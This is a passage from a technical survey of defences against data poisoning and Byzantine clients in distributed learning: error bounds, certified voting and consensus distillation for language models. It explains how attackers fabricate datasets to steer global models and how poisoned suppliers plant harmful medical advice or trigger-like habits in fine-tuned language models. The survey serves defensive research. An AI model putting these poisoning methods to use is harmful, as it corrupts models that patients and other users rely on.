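which differs from ∇F_H by at most αA. Gradient descent comes to rest where this mean is zero, and at that point ∇F_H has a length of at most αA. The remaining error, measured as the squared length of ∇F_H, is therefore at most α²A². The theorem gives the same order for training with momentum and random batches, after enough rounds.

Suppose a robust rule's output always differs from the honest mean by at most ρ times the largest honest deviation from that mean. The remaining error is then of order ρ²ξ². Peng and colleagues show that ρ cannot be lower than the smaller of α/(1 − 2α) and 1.

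They also prove a lower bound of order

α² · min(A², ξ²)

for any algorithm whose output does not depend on the clients' names. This agrees with the earlier floor of order αG². If a small fraction α of the honest clients lie at a distance ξ from the rest, the variance G² is about αξ², so αG² is about α²ξ².

The mean's error is therefore of the best possible order if A is at most of the same order as ξ. Peng and colleagues show when this holds for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes. Whatever the label, the gradient for one record is at most twice as long as the input vector, which limits how much wrong labels can change a client's gradient.

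If each honest client also holds a class of its own, the honest gradients differ by a similar amount, so a client with only sixes is about as unusual as one that labels all its threes as sixes. If the honest clients are alike, ξ is small but A may still be large, and a robust rule can do much better than the mean.

The table compares the bounds when A and ξ are of the same order. The FABA rule repeatedly discards the update furthest from the current mean.

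| Rule | Order of the error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | α²ξ² | 0.01 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| FABA | α²ξ²/(1 − 3α)² | 0.020 ξ² | 9 ξ² |
| Centered clipping | αξ² | 0.10 ξ² | 0.30 ξ² |

These upper bounds omit constants, and the entry for the trimmed mean also omits a factor that can grow with the number of honest clients or parameters. For small α, the bounds for the mean, the trimmed mean and FABA depend on α and ξ in the same way, so the theory alone doesn't establish that the mean beats the other two. The bound for the mean also holds when most clients are poisoned, but it is then of little use because it allows an error near A², which is about as large as the differences between the clients.

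### Experiments with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with nine honest clients and one poisoned client, which relabelled each digit b as 9 − b with a given probability. They used the parameter of a Dirichlet distribution to vary how unevenly the digits were spread across the clients. At 5, the clients have similar mixes of digits, and at 0.01, nearly all the examples of any given digit are at a single client. LFighter, a defence against flipped labels, clusters the clients' gradients and discards those that appear poisoned. The table gives the accuracy in percent for some of their settings.

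| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

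With the most uneven split and no flipped labels, the trimmed mean scores more than 14 percentage points lower than the mean does. As in the children's hospital example, it removes honest information when there is no attack to defend against.

The mean had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations that Peng and colleagues tested, including all six without flipped labels. It was the most accurate at only one of the six flipping rates when the parameter was 5, but at all six when the parameter was 0.01. At values in between, the best choice depends on the strength of the attack. At 0.1, which *Fixing by Mixing* classes as extreme heterogeneity, the mean's accuracy was 11 points lower than LFighter's when the poisoned client flipped every label.

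Peng and colleagues recommend the mean if the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or if the disturbance from poisoned labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. A server would find it hard to check either condition, because measuring ξ and A requires knowing which clients are honest. The comparison also leaves out bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, which were designed for heterogeneous data.

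### Networks without a server

In a decentralized network, each client trains its own model on its own data, then combines it with the models of the clients it is connected to. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to such networks. In its weighted mean, the weights each client assigns to models sum to one, and so do the weights its own model receives across the network.

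Combining models with such weights leaves the average of all N models unchanged, so that average moves almost as it would if a server took the plain mean. The remaining error is again of order α²A². The pattern of connections affects how quickly the clients' models come to agree, but not this error.

A robust rule works with only one neighbourhood at a time, so its error depends on the local poisoned fraction α_loc, which is the largest share of poisoned clients in any honest client's neighbourhood, counting the client itself. When A and ξ are of the same order, the best guarantee for robust rules that always follow a unanimous honest majority is of order α_loc²ξ², compared with α²ξ² for the weighted mean.

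Peng and colleagues tested three networks of ten clients, one of them poisoned. In the first, which they call a two-castle graph, α_loc is 1/9, barely more than α = 1/10, and the two expressions differ by a factor of only 1.2. In the second, a fan, the poisoned client is connected to all the others, and the honest clients are connected to each other in a line. The honest clients at the ends of the line have one honest neighbour and one poisoned one, so α_loc is 1/3 and the factor is 11. In the third, all the clients form a line and the poisoned one separates the honest clients into two groups, so a rule that ignores the poisoned client cuts the only connection between the groups.

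The team trained a softmax regression on handwritten digits and a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes. When each client had its own classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate method on the line and the fan, and among the best on the two-castle graph. When all clients had similar data, robust rules did about as well as the weighted mean or better. The proofs cover only full gradients, but the larger network, which was trained on random batches, showed the same pattern.

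### Arbitrary updates

In the fan, honest information can pass through the poisoned client because that client combines and forwards models as the protocol requires. A Byzantine client in the same position could send any model to every other client.

The results for the mean all require A to be finite. Byzantine clients can send arbitrary updates, which have no such limit, so these results don't guarantee protection against even one Byzantine client.

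Peng and colleagues note that the assumption can also fail under general data poisoning. In softmax regression, the limit on a gradient's length grows in proportion to the size of the inputs. A client that can alter its inputs as well as its labels could therefore multiply its inputs by 1,000 and raise A accordingly, unless the inputs are kept within a fixed range.

However, the argument for the mean uses only the limit on how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest average, not the labels themselves. Suppose the server shortens every update to a length of at most τ, and no honest update is longer than that. Then A is at most 2τ even for Byzantine clients, and with full gradients the error of the mean is at most 4α²τ². If honest updates are long but nearly identical, ξ is much smaller than τ, and a robust rule still has a far better guarantee than the mean.

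## Corrupted data and corrupted updates

A hospital that sends its records to a central server can only poison data, while one that computes its own updates can act as a Byzantine client and send any vector. This extra freedom may not help an attacker much, because a robust aggregation rule limits the effect of extreme vectors, and a client that can only poison its data can still choose its records carefully. Whether it helps at all depends on how the system trains and which kind of error matters.

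### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, identified a family of systems in which arbitrary updates add essentially nothing. In personalized federated learning, each client i has its own model θᵢ, and a global model ρ links these local models. The system minimizes

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²,

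where Lᵢ is the total loss on client i's data and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the local models towards ρ. In each round, the server sends out ρ. Each client updates θᵢ and returns the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θᵢ). The server adds up these gradients and takes a step.

Suppose an attacker moves ρ to some target by sending arbitrary gradients, and these gradients settle down to a fixed vector g. The attacker can get the same result with data alone:

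1. It looks for a local model θ that would produce the gradient g once ρ is at the target. Solving 2λ(ρ − θ) = g gives θ = ρ − g/(2λ).
2. It makes up a large number of inputs, labels them with the model θ, and then follows the protocol. With enough records, its local model comes as close to θ as it likes, which brings the global model as close to the target as it likes.

For example, suppose ten honest clients have so much data that their one-parameter models stay at 0, and the attacker wants ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, the honest gradients add up to 20λ, so the attacker has to send −20λ, which corresponds to a local model of 1 + 10 = 11. In a linear regression, the attacker would submit records that follow y = 11x. The global model is the mean of the 11 local models, which is 1.

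Data poisoning can produce such large gradients because the clients send gradients of the penalty. A loss gradient may be bounded, but the penalty's gradient grows with the distance between ρ and the local model, and a client with enough data can move its local model any distance.

### What the equivalence assumes

The second step relies on a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning. It requires that a client who supplies enough honest data recover its preferred model, whatever the other clients submit. Honest users would want this property because they might gain little from taking part without it. But it also helps the attacker, because the attacker's fabricated records look like those of an honest user with unusual preferences. In their 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property.

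The theorem also requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a gradient attack that converges. It assumes one attacker and fixed data from the other clients, with no limit on how many records the attacker can submit. The number of records matters because Lᵢ is a sum. If Lᵢ were an average, extra records would not help a client's own loss outweigh the penalty, and the client might never recover its preferred model.

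Deep neural networks generally don't have the required property. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so there is no single preferred model to recover. The theory still applies to the last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs with any internal representation it needs.

An attack may need few records. In linear regression, one record is enough, but the size of its input grows in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check could catch it. About N² records with inputs of ordinary size have the same effect. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested one attacker against ten honest clients, each with 6,000 images of handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. It succeeded with 2,000 fabricated images close to the boundaries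 between classes, where labels are most informative. These images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack restricted to valid images needed significantly more.

Replacing the squared penalty with the plain distance λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖ limits the length of each client's gradient to at most λ. If the local models are fixed, ρ is their geometric median. The equivalence still holds, but both kinds of attack become weaker, and the gradient attack that had taken over the digit model failed.

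Farhadkhani and colleagues also use the equivalence to extend impossibility results for Byzantine clients to data poisoning. If honest clients prefer different models, no algorithm can guarantee that its global model will be closer to the average of those models than α/(1 − α) times the largest distance between any two of them. At α = 0.2, this limit is a quarter of that largest distance.

### The same order of error under both attacks

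The server in the 2022 theorem adds up the gradients it receives. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) instead studied servers that use a robust aggregation rule. They found that, for a large class of losses, defending against Byzantine clients is not excessive even if real clients can only poison their data.

As before, F_H is the average loss of the honest clients. The class consists of smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a constant μ > 0 such that, at every θ,

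‖∇F_H(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F_H(θ) − min F_H).

The gradient can therefore be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Every strongly convex function satisfies the condition, and so do some non-convex ones, such as θ² + 3 sin²θ, whose only local minimum is the global one. The variance of gradients is at most G² across honest clients and at most σ² across single records within a client.

When malicious clients only poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee an excess honest loss below order αG²/μ. The trimmed mean with client momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine clients, which can send arbitrary updates.

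The lower bound holds because the server can't tell whether a few hospitals with unusual data are malicious or honest. An attacker can exploit this by submitting a dataset that an honest hospital might have had, and doesn't need to send updates that no dataset could produce. More extreme updates gain the attacker little, because the server trims them.

The number of rounds needed to come within ε of this error is at least of order

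(α + 1/N) · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) log(Q₀/ε),

where L measures the smoothness of the loss and Q₀ is the excess loss at the start. With four malicious hospitals out of 20, the factor α + 1/N is 0.25, while it would be 0.05 if all were honest, so the first term is five times as large. The guarantee against Byzantine clients has the same form, except that it multiplies the first term by the condition number L/μ. The two bounds match only if L/μ stays below a constant, though Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable for PL losses.

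In such results, "optimal" refers to the order of the error. For four malicious hospitals out of 20, the constants in the proofs imply that poisoning can force an error of at least about 0.06 G²/μ and that a Byzantine attack leaves an error of at most 12 G²/μ. Byzantine clients could therefore do almost 200 times as much harm as poisoning without contradicting the theorem. The result also covers only untargeted attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open how the two compare for targeted attacks on robust methods.

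### Datasets that are only partly poisoned

Honest hospitals can have some corrupted records too. Suppose that, besides controlling a fraction α of the clients, the adversary corrupts a fraction ν of the records at every other client. The best possible excess loss on the clean records is then of order

(αG² + νσ²)/μ.

Trimming at both the clients and the server achieves this. Each honest client computes a gradient for every record and sends the server the trimmed mean of these gradients. The server then takes a trimmed mean across clients. Because the clients use all their records in every round, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

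Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for the same overall fraction of corrupted records, fully poisoned clients are the greater threat when clients' data differ strongly. By their formula, this is true if G² exceeds σ², meaning that average gradients vary more between clients than the gradients of single records vary within a client.

When the sources are alike, scattered poison can instead do more damage than the same amount concentrated in a few sources. If 20 hospitals each draw 1,000 patients from the same distribution, G² is only about σ²/1,000, so scattered poison can do about 1,000 times as much damage. Comparing hospitals doesn't help against scattered poison, because every hospital has the same share of it.

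### Where arbitrary updates do more harm

The 2024 comparison assumes that honest clients draw fresh records in every round. Most clients instead reuse a fixed dataset, so a model can fit the training records better than it fits new cases. The model's excess risk then has two parts. The optimization error is its average loss on the honest training records minus the lowest possible average loss on them. The generalization error is its risk minus its average loss on those records.

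*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic stability to compare how the two kinds of attack affect the generalization error. A learner is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one honest training record changes the learned model's expected loss on any case by at most ε. The expected generalization error is then at most ε, because a model that hardly depends on any single record can't fit that record much better than a new one.

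They analysed gradient descent with an aggregation rule called SMEA. It considers every set of k updates, picks the set whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages it. The loss is convex and smooth, and no record has a gradient longer than C. After T rounds with learning rate η, stability worsens by ηC²T times a term of order

α/(1 − α) under data poisoning,

√(α/(1 − 2α)) under a Byzantine attack, if α is at least one third.

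When eight of 20 clients misbehave, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. The next table includes the constants from the proofs, in units of ηC²T, for 1,000 records per client.

| Misbehaving clients | Worst case with poisoned data, at most | Worst case with Byzantine clients, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8 of 20 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 499 of 1,000 | 1.99 | 8.90 |

With 20 honest clients and plain averaging, the bound would be 0.0001. Either kind of attack can therefore make training thousands of times more sensitive to a single record. The difference between the two kinds of attack is small compared with that increase, unless nearly half the clients misbehave.

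In an example of the proof's Byzantine attack, eight of 20 clients are attackers and the model has one parameter. Six honest clients have a gradient of C and six have a gradient of −C, so the honest mean is 0. The attackers all send 2.06C. SMEA averages the set of 12 updates with the smallest variance, which consists of the eight from the attackers and four of those at C, and gets 1.71C. The attackers also watch one honest client. If one of its records is different, they send a huge value instead, which SMEA discards, and the aggregate returns almost to 0. One record therefore determines whether the model stays nearly still or moves a long way in every round.

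Poisoned clients can't do this, because their gradients are never longer than C and they have to choose their data before training starts. But they can still exploit abrupt changes in which clients the rule averages. Suppose that three clients have gradients of −C, 0 and just under C, so that SMEA averages the last two. Changing one record can move the middle gradient slightly closer to −C, which makes SMEA average the first two instead and reverses the direction of the update.

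Boudou and colleagues proved a difference in order between the rates for Byzantine clients and for poisoning only when at least a third of the clients are Byzantine. Below a third, their lower bound for Byzantine clients has the same order as the rate for poisoning, and they conjecture that this bound is the true rate for gradient descent with SMEA. If they are right, arbitrary updates are worse than poisoned data only by a constant factor in this range, which matters most in practice.

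Stability gives only an upper limit on the generalization error, so Boudou and colleagues also constructed a problem, with one record per client, in which the error equals the stability divided by 4k. They simulated five rounds with 15 clients, of which one to seven misbehaved, and set η = C = 1. For the worst poisoning attack, the measured error closely matched the theoretical values, which rise from about 0.03 with one poisoned client to 0.31 with seven. A Byzantine attack tuned to stay just within the range that SMEA accepts caused a clearly larger error, even when fewer than a third of the clients were Byzantine.

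The simulation uses a purpose-built one-parameter problem, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how much it matters on real data. Boudou and colleagues point to earlier experiments on realistic datasets in which Byzantine attacks lowered test accuracy more than poisoning did. Their theorem shows that such a gap can be inherent, but part of the gap in those experiments may still be due to weak poisoning attacks.

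Uniform convergence also limits how much this separation can matter, since it holds for every model in the class at once. If the honest clients together hold km records and the loss is bounded, neither kind of attack can push the generalization error above s(km, δ), except with probability δ. This bound is small for a logistic regression on many thousands of patients, so the two attacks can differ little in the generalization error they cause, but for a large neural network it may be too large to rule out a substantial difference.

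### How the results fit together

These results compare different quantities:

| Work | Quantity compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Global models that one attacker can reach in a personalized system | Equal, given enough fabricated data |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Excess honest loss with a robust rule | Same order for PL losses with a bounded condition number |
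| Boudou and colleagues, 2026 | Generalization error with SMEA on fixed datasets | Byzantine clients can do strictly more harm if α ≥ 1/3 |

An analysis of optimization error depends only on how far each round's aggregate lies from the honest mean. A robust rule limits that distance whatever the clients send, so it matters little whether they computed their updates from a dataset. A stability analysis compares two entire training runs on slightly different data. Poisoned clients compute gradients of the same smooth loss on the same records in both runs, so their behavior is predictable, while Byzantine clients can behave completely differently in the second run.

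The timing of the attack also matters. In the 2022 theorem, the attacker tailors its dataset to the other clients' data. The poisoners in Boudou and colleagues' work know only the honest distributions, so they can't react to a particular honest record. The fixed-set adversary of Konstantinov and colleagues reads all the datasets before writing its own, so it could make its poisoned data depend on a single honest record. The stability bound for poisoning would then no longer apply, although the adversary still couldn't produce gradients longer than C.

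### Choosing between data and updates

A server that collects data computes every gradient itself, so no client can send an update that no data could produce, or react to what others send during training. If the server keeps a record of who sent what, it can compute one gradient per source and combine them with a robust rule. This gives the same optimization guarantees as in federated learning, and the smaller stability bound applies as long as the poisoners haven't seen the honest data.

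The server can also inspect the records and compare whole datasets, as the discrepancy filter requires. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* that faults are easier to detect when the whole dataset is visible within the network than in federated learning.

Robust aggregation is still necessary when collecting data, because poisoned data alone can force an error of order αG²/μ. The plain mean is a reasonable alternative mainly when attackers can only change labels and honest sources differ greatly.

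Hospitals that cannot share their records can get part of the same protection from zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Each hospital would commit to a dataset before training, then prove that its inputs lie in an allowed range and that each update follows from the committed records. A Byzantine client could then do no more than poison its data. Boudou and colleagues recommend combining these proofs with robust aggregation, because a hospital can still commit to false records. The extra computation is most justified when a large share of the clients may be malicious and the model is large relative to the honest data. With a few suspect hospitals and a simple model, the proven benefit over a robust rule alone is small.

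## Separate models for each source, combined by vote or distillation

A server can also keep the sources separate during training. Each hospital, or each group of hospitals, trains a complete model, and the server combines only the models' predictions. If every model has one vote, a poisoned hospital can ruin its own model but can't affect the others.

### How many corrupted models a vote can absorb

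Suppose that, for one patient, the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b. A corrupted model does the most damage if it switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After t such switches, the leader has a − t votes and the runner-up has b + t, so the leader still wins if

t < (a − b)/2.

If 20 models split 14 to 6, half the margin is 4. Three corrupted models can only narrow the vote to 11 to 9, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Four can force a 10–10 tie, so the outcome depends on how the server breaks ties. A common rule is to pick the class with the lower number. If death is class 0 and survival is class 1, ties go to death, so a 14–6 vote for death withstands four corrupted models and one for survival withstands only three.

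The argument also works in reverse, starting from a vote that may already include corrupt models. If the observed vote is 14 to 6 and at most three models are corrupt, replacing those three with honest models could not change the winner. The operator therefore knows that 20 honest hospitals would have made the same prediction.

Even a unanimous vote can be overturned if about half the models are corrupted, which matches the one-half limit for learners without trusted data.

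### Dividing a dataset into parts

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) used this vote to protect a single dataset from poisoned records. They assigned each record to one of many parts, trained a separate model on each part and took a vote among the models.

The certificate holds only if a poisoned record leaves all the other parts and their models unchanged. Levine and Feizi therefore assign records to parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that depends only on the record, so adding a new record can't move the old ones. They also sort the records in each part and fix the random seed, so that training on the same part always gives the same model. Inserting or deleting a record then affects one model. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it can affect two.

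The table shows their results for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The median certificate is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which the method guarantees a correct prediction on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
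| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Dividing the data into more parts gives more votes but leaves each model less data to learn from. On the digits, this trade is worthwhile, because the combined vote of 3,000 models is correct on 93% of images even though each model is right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, dividing the data further weakens the models so much that both the accuracy and the certificate fall.

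If an accurate model needs s records, a dataset of M records can train about M/s models, and their vote can withstand on the order of M/s poisoned records. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the models use the most data-efficient learner, no defence can withstand more than a constant factor times as many. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the number of poisoned records the vote is guaranteed to withstand by using each record in several models.

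Splitting the data lowers accuracy much less when attackers can only flip labels, because every model can then safely learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 45% to 89%, and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels.

### Dividing the clients into groups

Certificates that count records offer little protection against a malicious hospital, which can corrupt every record it holds. If a dataset is split into 50 parts, a thousand poisoned records can easily reach all of them. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore divides the clients instead of the records. It trains each model by ordinary federated learning on a random group of clients, then combines the models' predictions by vote.

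A client can belong to several of these groups, so the certificate has to allow for every group a malicious client might join. With 1,000 clients and groups of ten, 20 malicious clients appear in about 18% of all possible groups. The leading class is then safe if its share of the vote is more than about 37 percentage points above the runner-up's.

Cao, Jia and Gong measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote provably classifies correctly whatever a given number of malicious clients do. With 500 models and 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, certified accuracy was 88% on handwritten digits. This figure holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the server samples 500 groups of clients instead of training a model on every possible group. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

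*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with separate groups, in which a hash of the client's user ID determines its group. IDs are fixed at registration, so a malicious client can't change groups later and can spoil only one model. The simple bound (a − b)/2 then applies with certainty. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups and 100 of the clients malicious, certified accuracy on the digits was 81%, or 74% when the clients' data differed more. An image counted towards these figures only if the correct digit led by about 200 or more of the 500 votes.

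Clients don't have to do extra work, because each trains with only one group and small groups need fewer rounds. In one test, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while a single model trained on all the clients took about 1,000. But the operator has to store all 500 models and query each one for every prediction.

Larger groups give each model more data, but one poisoned source can spoil its whole group. If 20 hospitals each train their own model, a unanimous vote withstands nine malicious hospitals. If they train in pairs, there are ten models, and a unanimous vote withstands four malicious hospitals. In groups of four, it withstands two. Using a median or trimmed mean within each group may help in practice, but it does not improve the certificate, because the certificate makes no assumptions about how the groups train.

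Separate models can also be less accurate when each source has little data. On the German credit data, where each source held at most 200 records, a majority vote among separate models had lower worst-case accuracy than FLEA.

With fixed groups, the server needs only the sum of the updates within each group, so voting is compatible with secure aggregation. Voting protects against poisoning only if registration is controlled, because an attacker who can create clients freely can place one in every group.

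### Groups that lack part of the data

A vote can recognize a digit only if enough of the models were trained on it. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with 100 clients who each held only two of the ten digits. Grouping similar clients together left each model with only two digits to train on, and with 50 training images per client, the vote was right only 26.7% of the time, even without an attack. Random groups worked much better, but some lacked certain digits by chance.

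CARVY-FL deliberately groups clients with different data. Every client first trains briefly and sends an update, and the server clusters these updates to infer which clients have similar data. The server then builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. In this test, that produced 20 groups of five clients, and each group had all ten digits.

Without an attack, CARVY-FL and FLCert were both about 90% accurate. But CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, and FLCert's with only up to two. Certified accuracy stayed above 60% with up to nine malicious clients for CARVY-FL and up to three for FLCert.

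These certificates have a weakness that random grouping avoids. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can influence which cluster it joins by manipulating its first update. A false update could also move honest clients between clusters. One attacker could then affect many models, but the certificate assumes that it affects only one. The figures therefore strictly apply only to attacks that begin after the server has fixed the clusters. Clustering also requires the server to see individual updates, so the method is no longer compatible with secure aggregation.

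### A guarantee for one prediction

A voting certificate applies to a single input, however rare, rather than to average error, so it can also cover a backdoor. Suppose a trigger makes three poisoned models out of 20 predict survival, while the other 17 still predict death. The backdoor fails, and an operator who knows that at most three models are corrupt can verify this from the vote alone.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection works only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. Small triggers usually meet this condition. Cao, Zhang and colleagues found about the same certified accuracy for images with and without a trigger.

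The certificate also requires no assumption about the honest data. The bound holds even when honest hospitals have very different patients, although the votes are then likely to be closer.

But the certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If all 20 hospitals record the same condition wrongly, their models will all predict the wrong answer, and the vote will certify it. A bound on excess risk, by contrast, limits how often the model is wrong if the bound's assumptions hold. The certificate also offers almost no protection when the vote is close, such as 11 to 9.

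Certified accuracy is a pessimistic estimate when an attacker targets many inputs at once. Levine and Feizi point out that it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of records to poison for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them, so the actual accuracy under attack may be much higher.

### Language models trained on data from several suppliers

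Companies that adapt a language model often buy training examples from several suppliers. One supplier's data may cause unwanted behavior, by design or by accident. A company can train a separate model on each supplier's data, but voting on whole answers rarely works, because two models almost never write exactly the same text. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, instead compare the models one token at a time.

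These methods assume that the learner knows which supplier provided each example, and that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. An unreliable supplier may corrupt all of its examples, and the learner doesn't need to know which suppliers are reliable or what the unwanted behaviours are.

The method, multi-source consensus distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These copies are the teachers.
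2. Take every prompt in the suppliers' data, discard the original answer and generate a new one. For each token, all the teachers receive the prompt and the answer so far, and a consensus rule combines their probabilities for the next token.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the prompts and new answers.

The student starts from the base model, so it inherits no weights from a poisoned teacher. Once it is trained, only the student is needed to make predictions, whereas the voting methods run every model for each prediction.

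The simplest consensus rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Suppose one teacher starts its answer with "Eagle" with probability 0.96 and "The" with probability 0.04, while another starts with "Topaz" with probability 0.95 and "The" with probability 0.05. The minimum is zero for both "Eagle" and "Topaz", so the combined answer starts with "The".

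Averaging would keep about half of each teacher's habit. Narang and colleagues prove that a common regularizer, which penalizes a student for differing from its teachers, has a similar problem. On its own, the penalty makes the student average the teachers' predictions, so one teacher can't prevent the student from learning another's habit.

A second rule, the base-relative minimum, compares each teacher's probabilities with the base model's. If all the teachers have moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the results as before.

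### Tests with jokes, animals and medical advice

In the first test, two suppliers each provided 1,000 examples for training Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. Both sets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to start with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student trained with the minimum rule ended 94% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either prefix. Another method, which accepts or rejects whole answers, answered none of the requests.

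In the second test, the suppliers' examples included lists of numbers generated by a model instructed to love pandas or eagles. The lists never mentioned animals, but training on them can still pass on the preference. The student trained with the base-relative rule ended 86% of its answers with a joke and named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model.

For a direct comparison with merging, Narang and colleagues trained six teacher models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five on harmful medical advice and one on sound advice. All six also learned to end their answers with a joke. The table shows results on 320 medical requests, where another language model judged the advice.

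| Method | Harmful advice | Joke ending |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Training on the merged data | 8.8% | 87.5% |
| Averaging the teachers' weight changes | 13.4% | 83.8% |
| Minimum rule, using the teachers directly | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| Base-relative rule, using the teachers directly | 1.6% | 78.4% |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 3.8% | 63.4% |

The student gave less than half as much harmful advice as the model trained on merged data, but it also lost more of the wanted behaviour. Distillation may not have caused all of that loss, because the student's test differed slightly from the others.

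Another test used a more practical skill, identifying what a user wants from a short request. Four teachers learned this skill, and one, two or three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The students identified the user's intent in 86% to 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the base model. They gave harmful advice in only two to four of 80 answers, even when three of the four teachers had learned to do so.

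A majority vote would have failed in that last case. The base-relative rule succeeded because one sound teacher was enough to block the harmful change, and the rule then fell back on the base model. The base model therefore plays much the same role as trusted data, and the fallback is only as safe as the base model.

All these suppliers were artificial, and the medical teachers with the same kind of advice had trained on the same data with different random seeds. Narang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their data to the consensus rule, and their method has no certificate. They mention a 2026 method by Ghitu and Wicker that certifies generated text through a vote among models on each token, but its certificate is based on the number of poisoned examples instead of poisoned suppliers.

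### When only some suppliers teach a useful skill

A veto also blocks useful behaviour that one supplier fails to teach. Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four suppliers' data, and under the minimum rule the joke ending disappeared from all 128 test answers. Differences in wording can have almost the same effect. When one supplier used "Joke:" and another "Humor:", only five of 128 answers had either ending. Treating similar phrases as partial agreement raised the number to 111.

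The learner can recover a skill that some suppliers don't teach by requiring only q teachers to agree. It gives each token the q-th highest of the probabilities that the teachers assign to it. With q = 3, the joke ending returned in 104 of the 128 answers, still without any of the suppliers' prefixes. In principle, q should exceed the number of suppliers that teach any one unwanted behaviour, but not the number that teach the wanted one.

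The medical test shows that this threshold is not strict. With q = 3, harmful advice appeared in 1 of 80 answers when one teacher had learned it, in 13 (16%) when two had, and in 36 when three had. Harmful answers may get through below the quorum because the rule compares probabilities for single tokens, and even a teacher that has not learned the advice may give some probability to the next word of a harmful answer.

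Suppose that only one of the four suppliers provides data on rare diseases. The second assumption then holds only if no supplier teaches anything unwanted, because a bad habit taught by even one supplier would have as much support as the useful skill. With q = 1, the student can learn about rare diseases, but it can also learn every supplier's bad habits. With q = 2 or more, the other three teachers keep the student close to the base model on rare diseases. No value of q can separate a skill taught by one supplier from a backdoor taught by one supplier, just as a robust average can't distinguish the honest children's hospital from an attacker.

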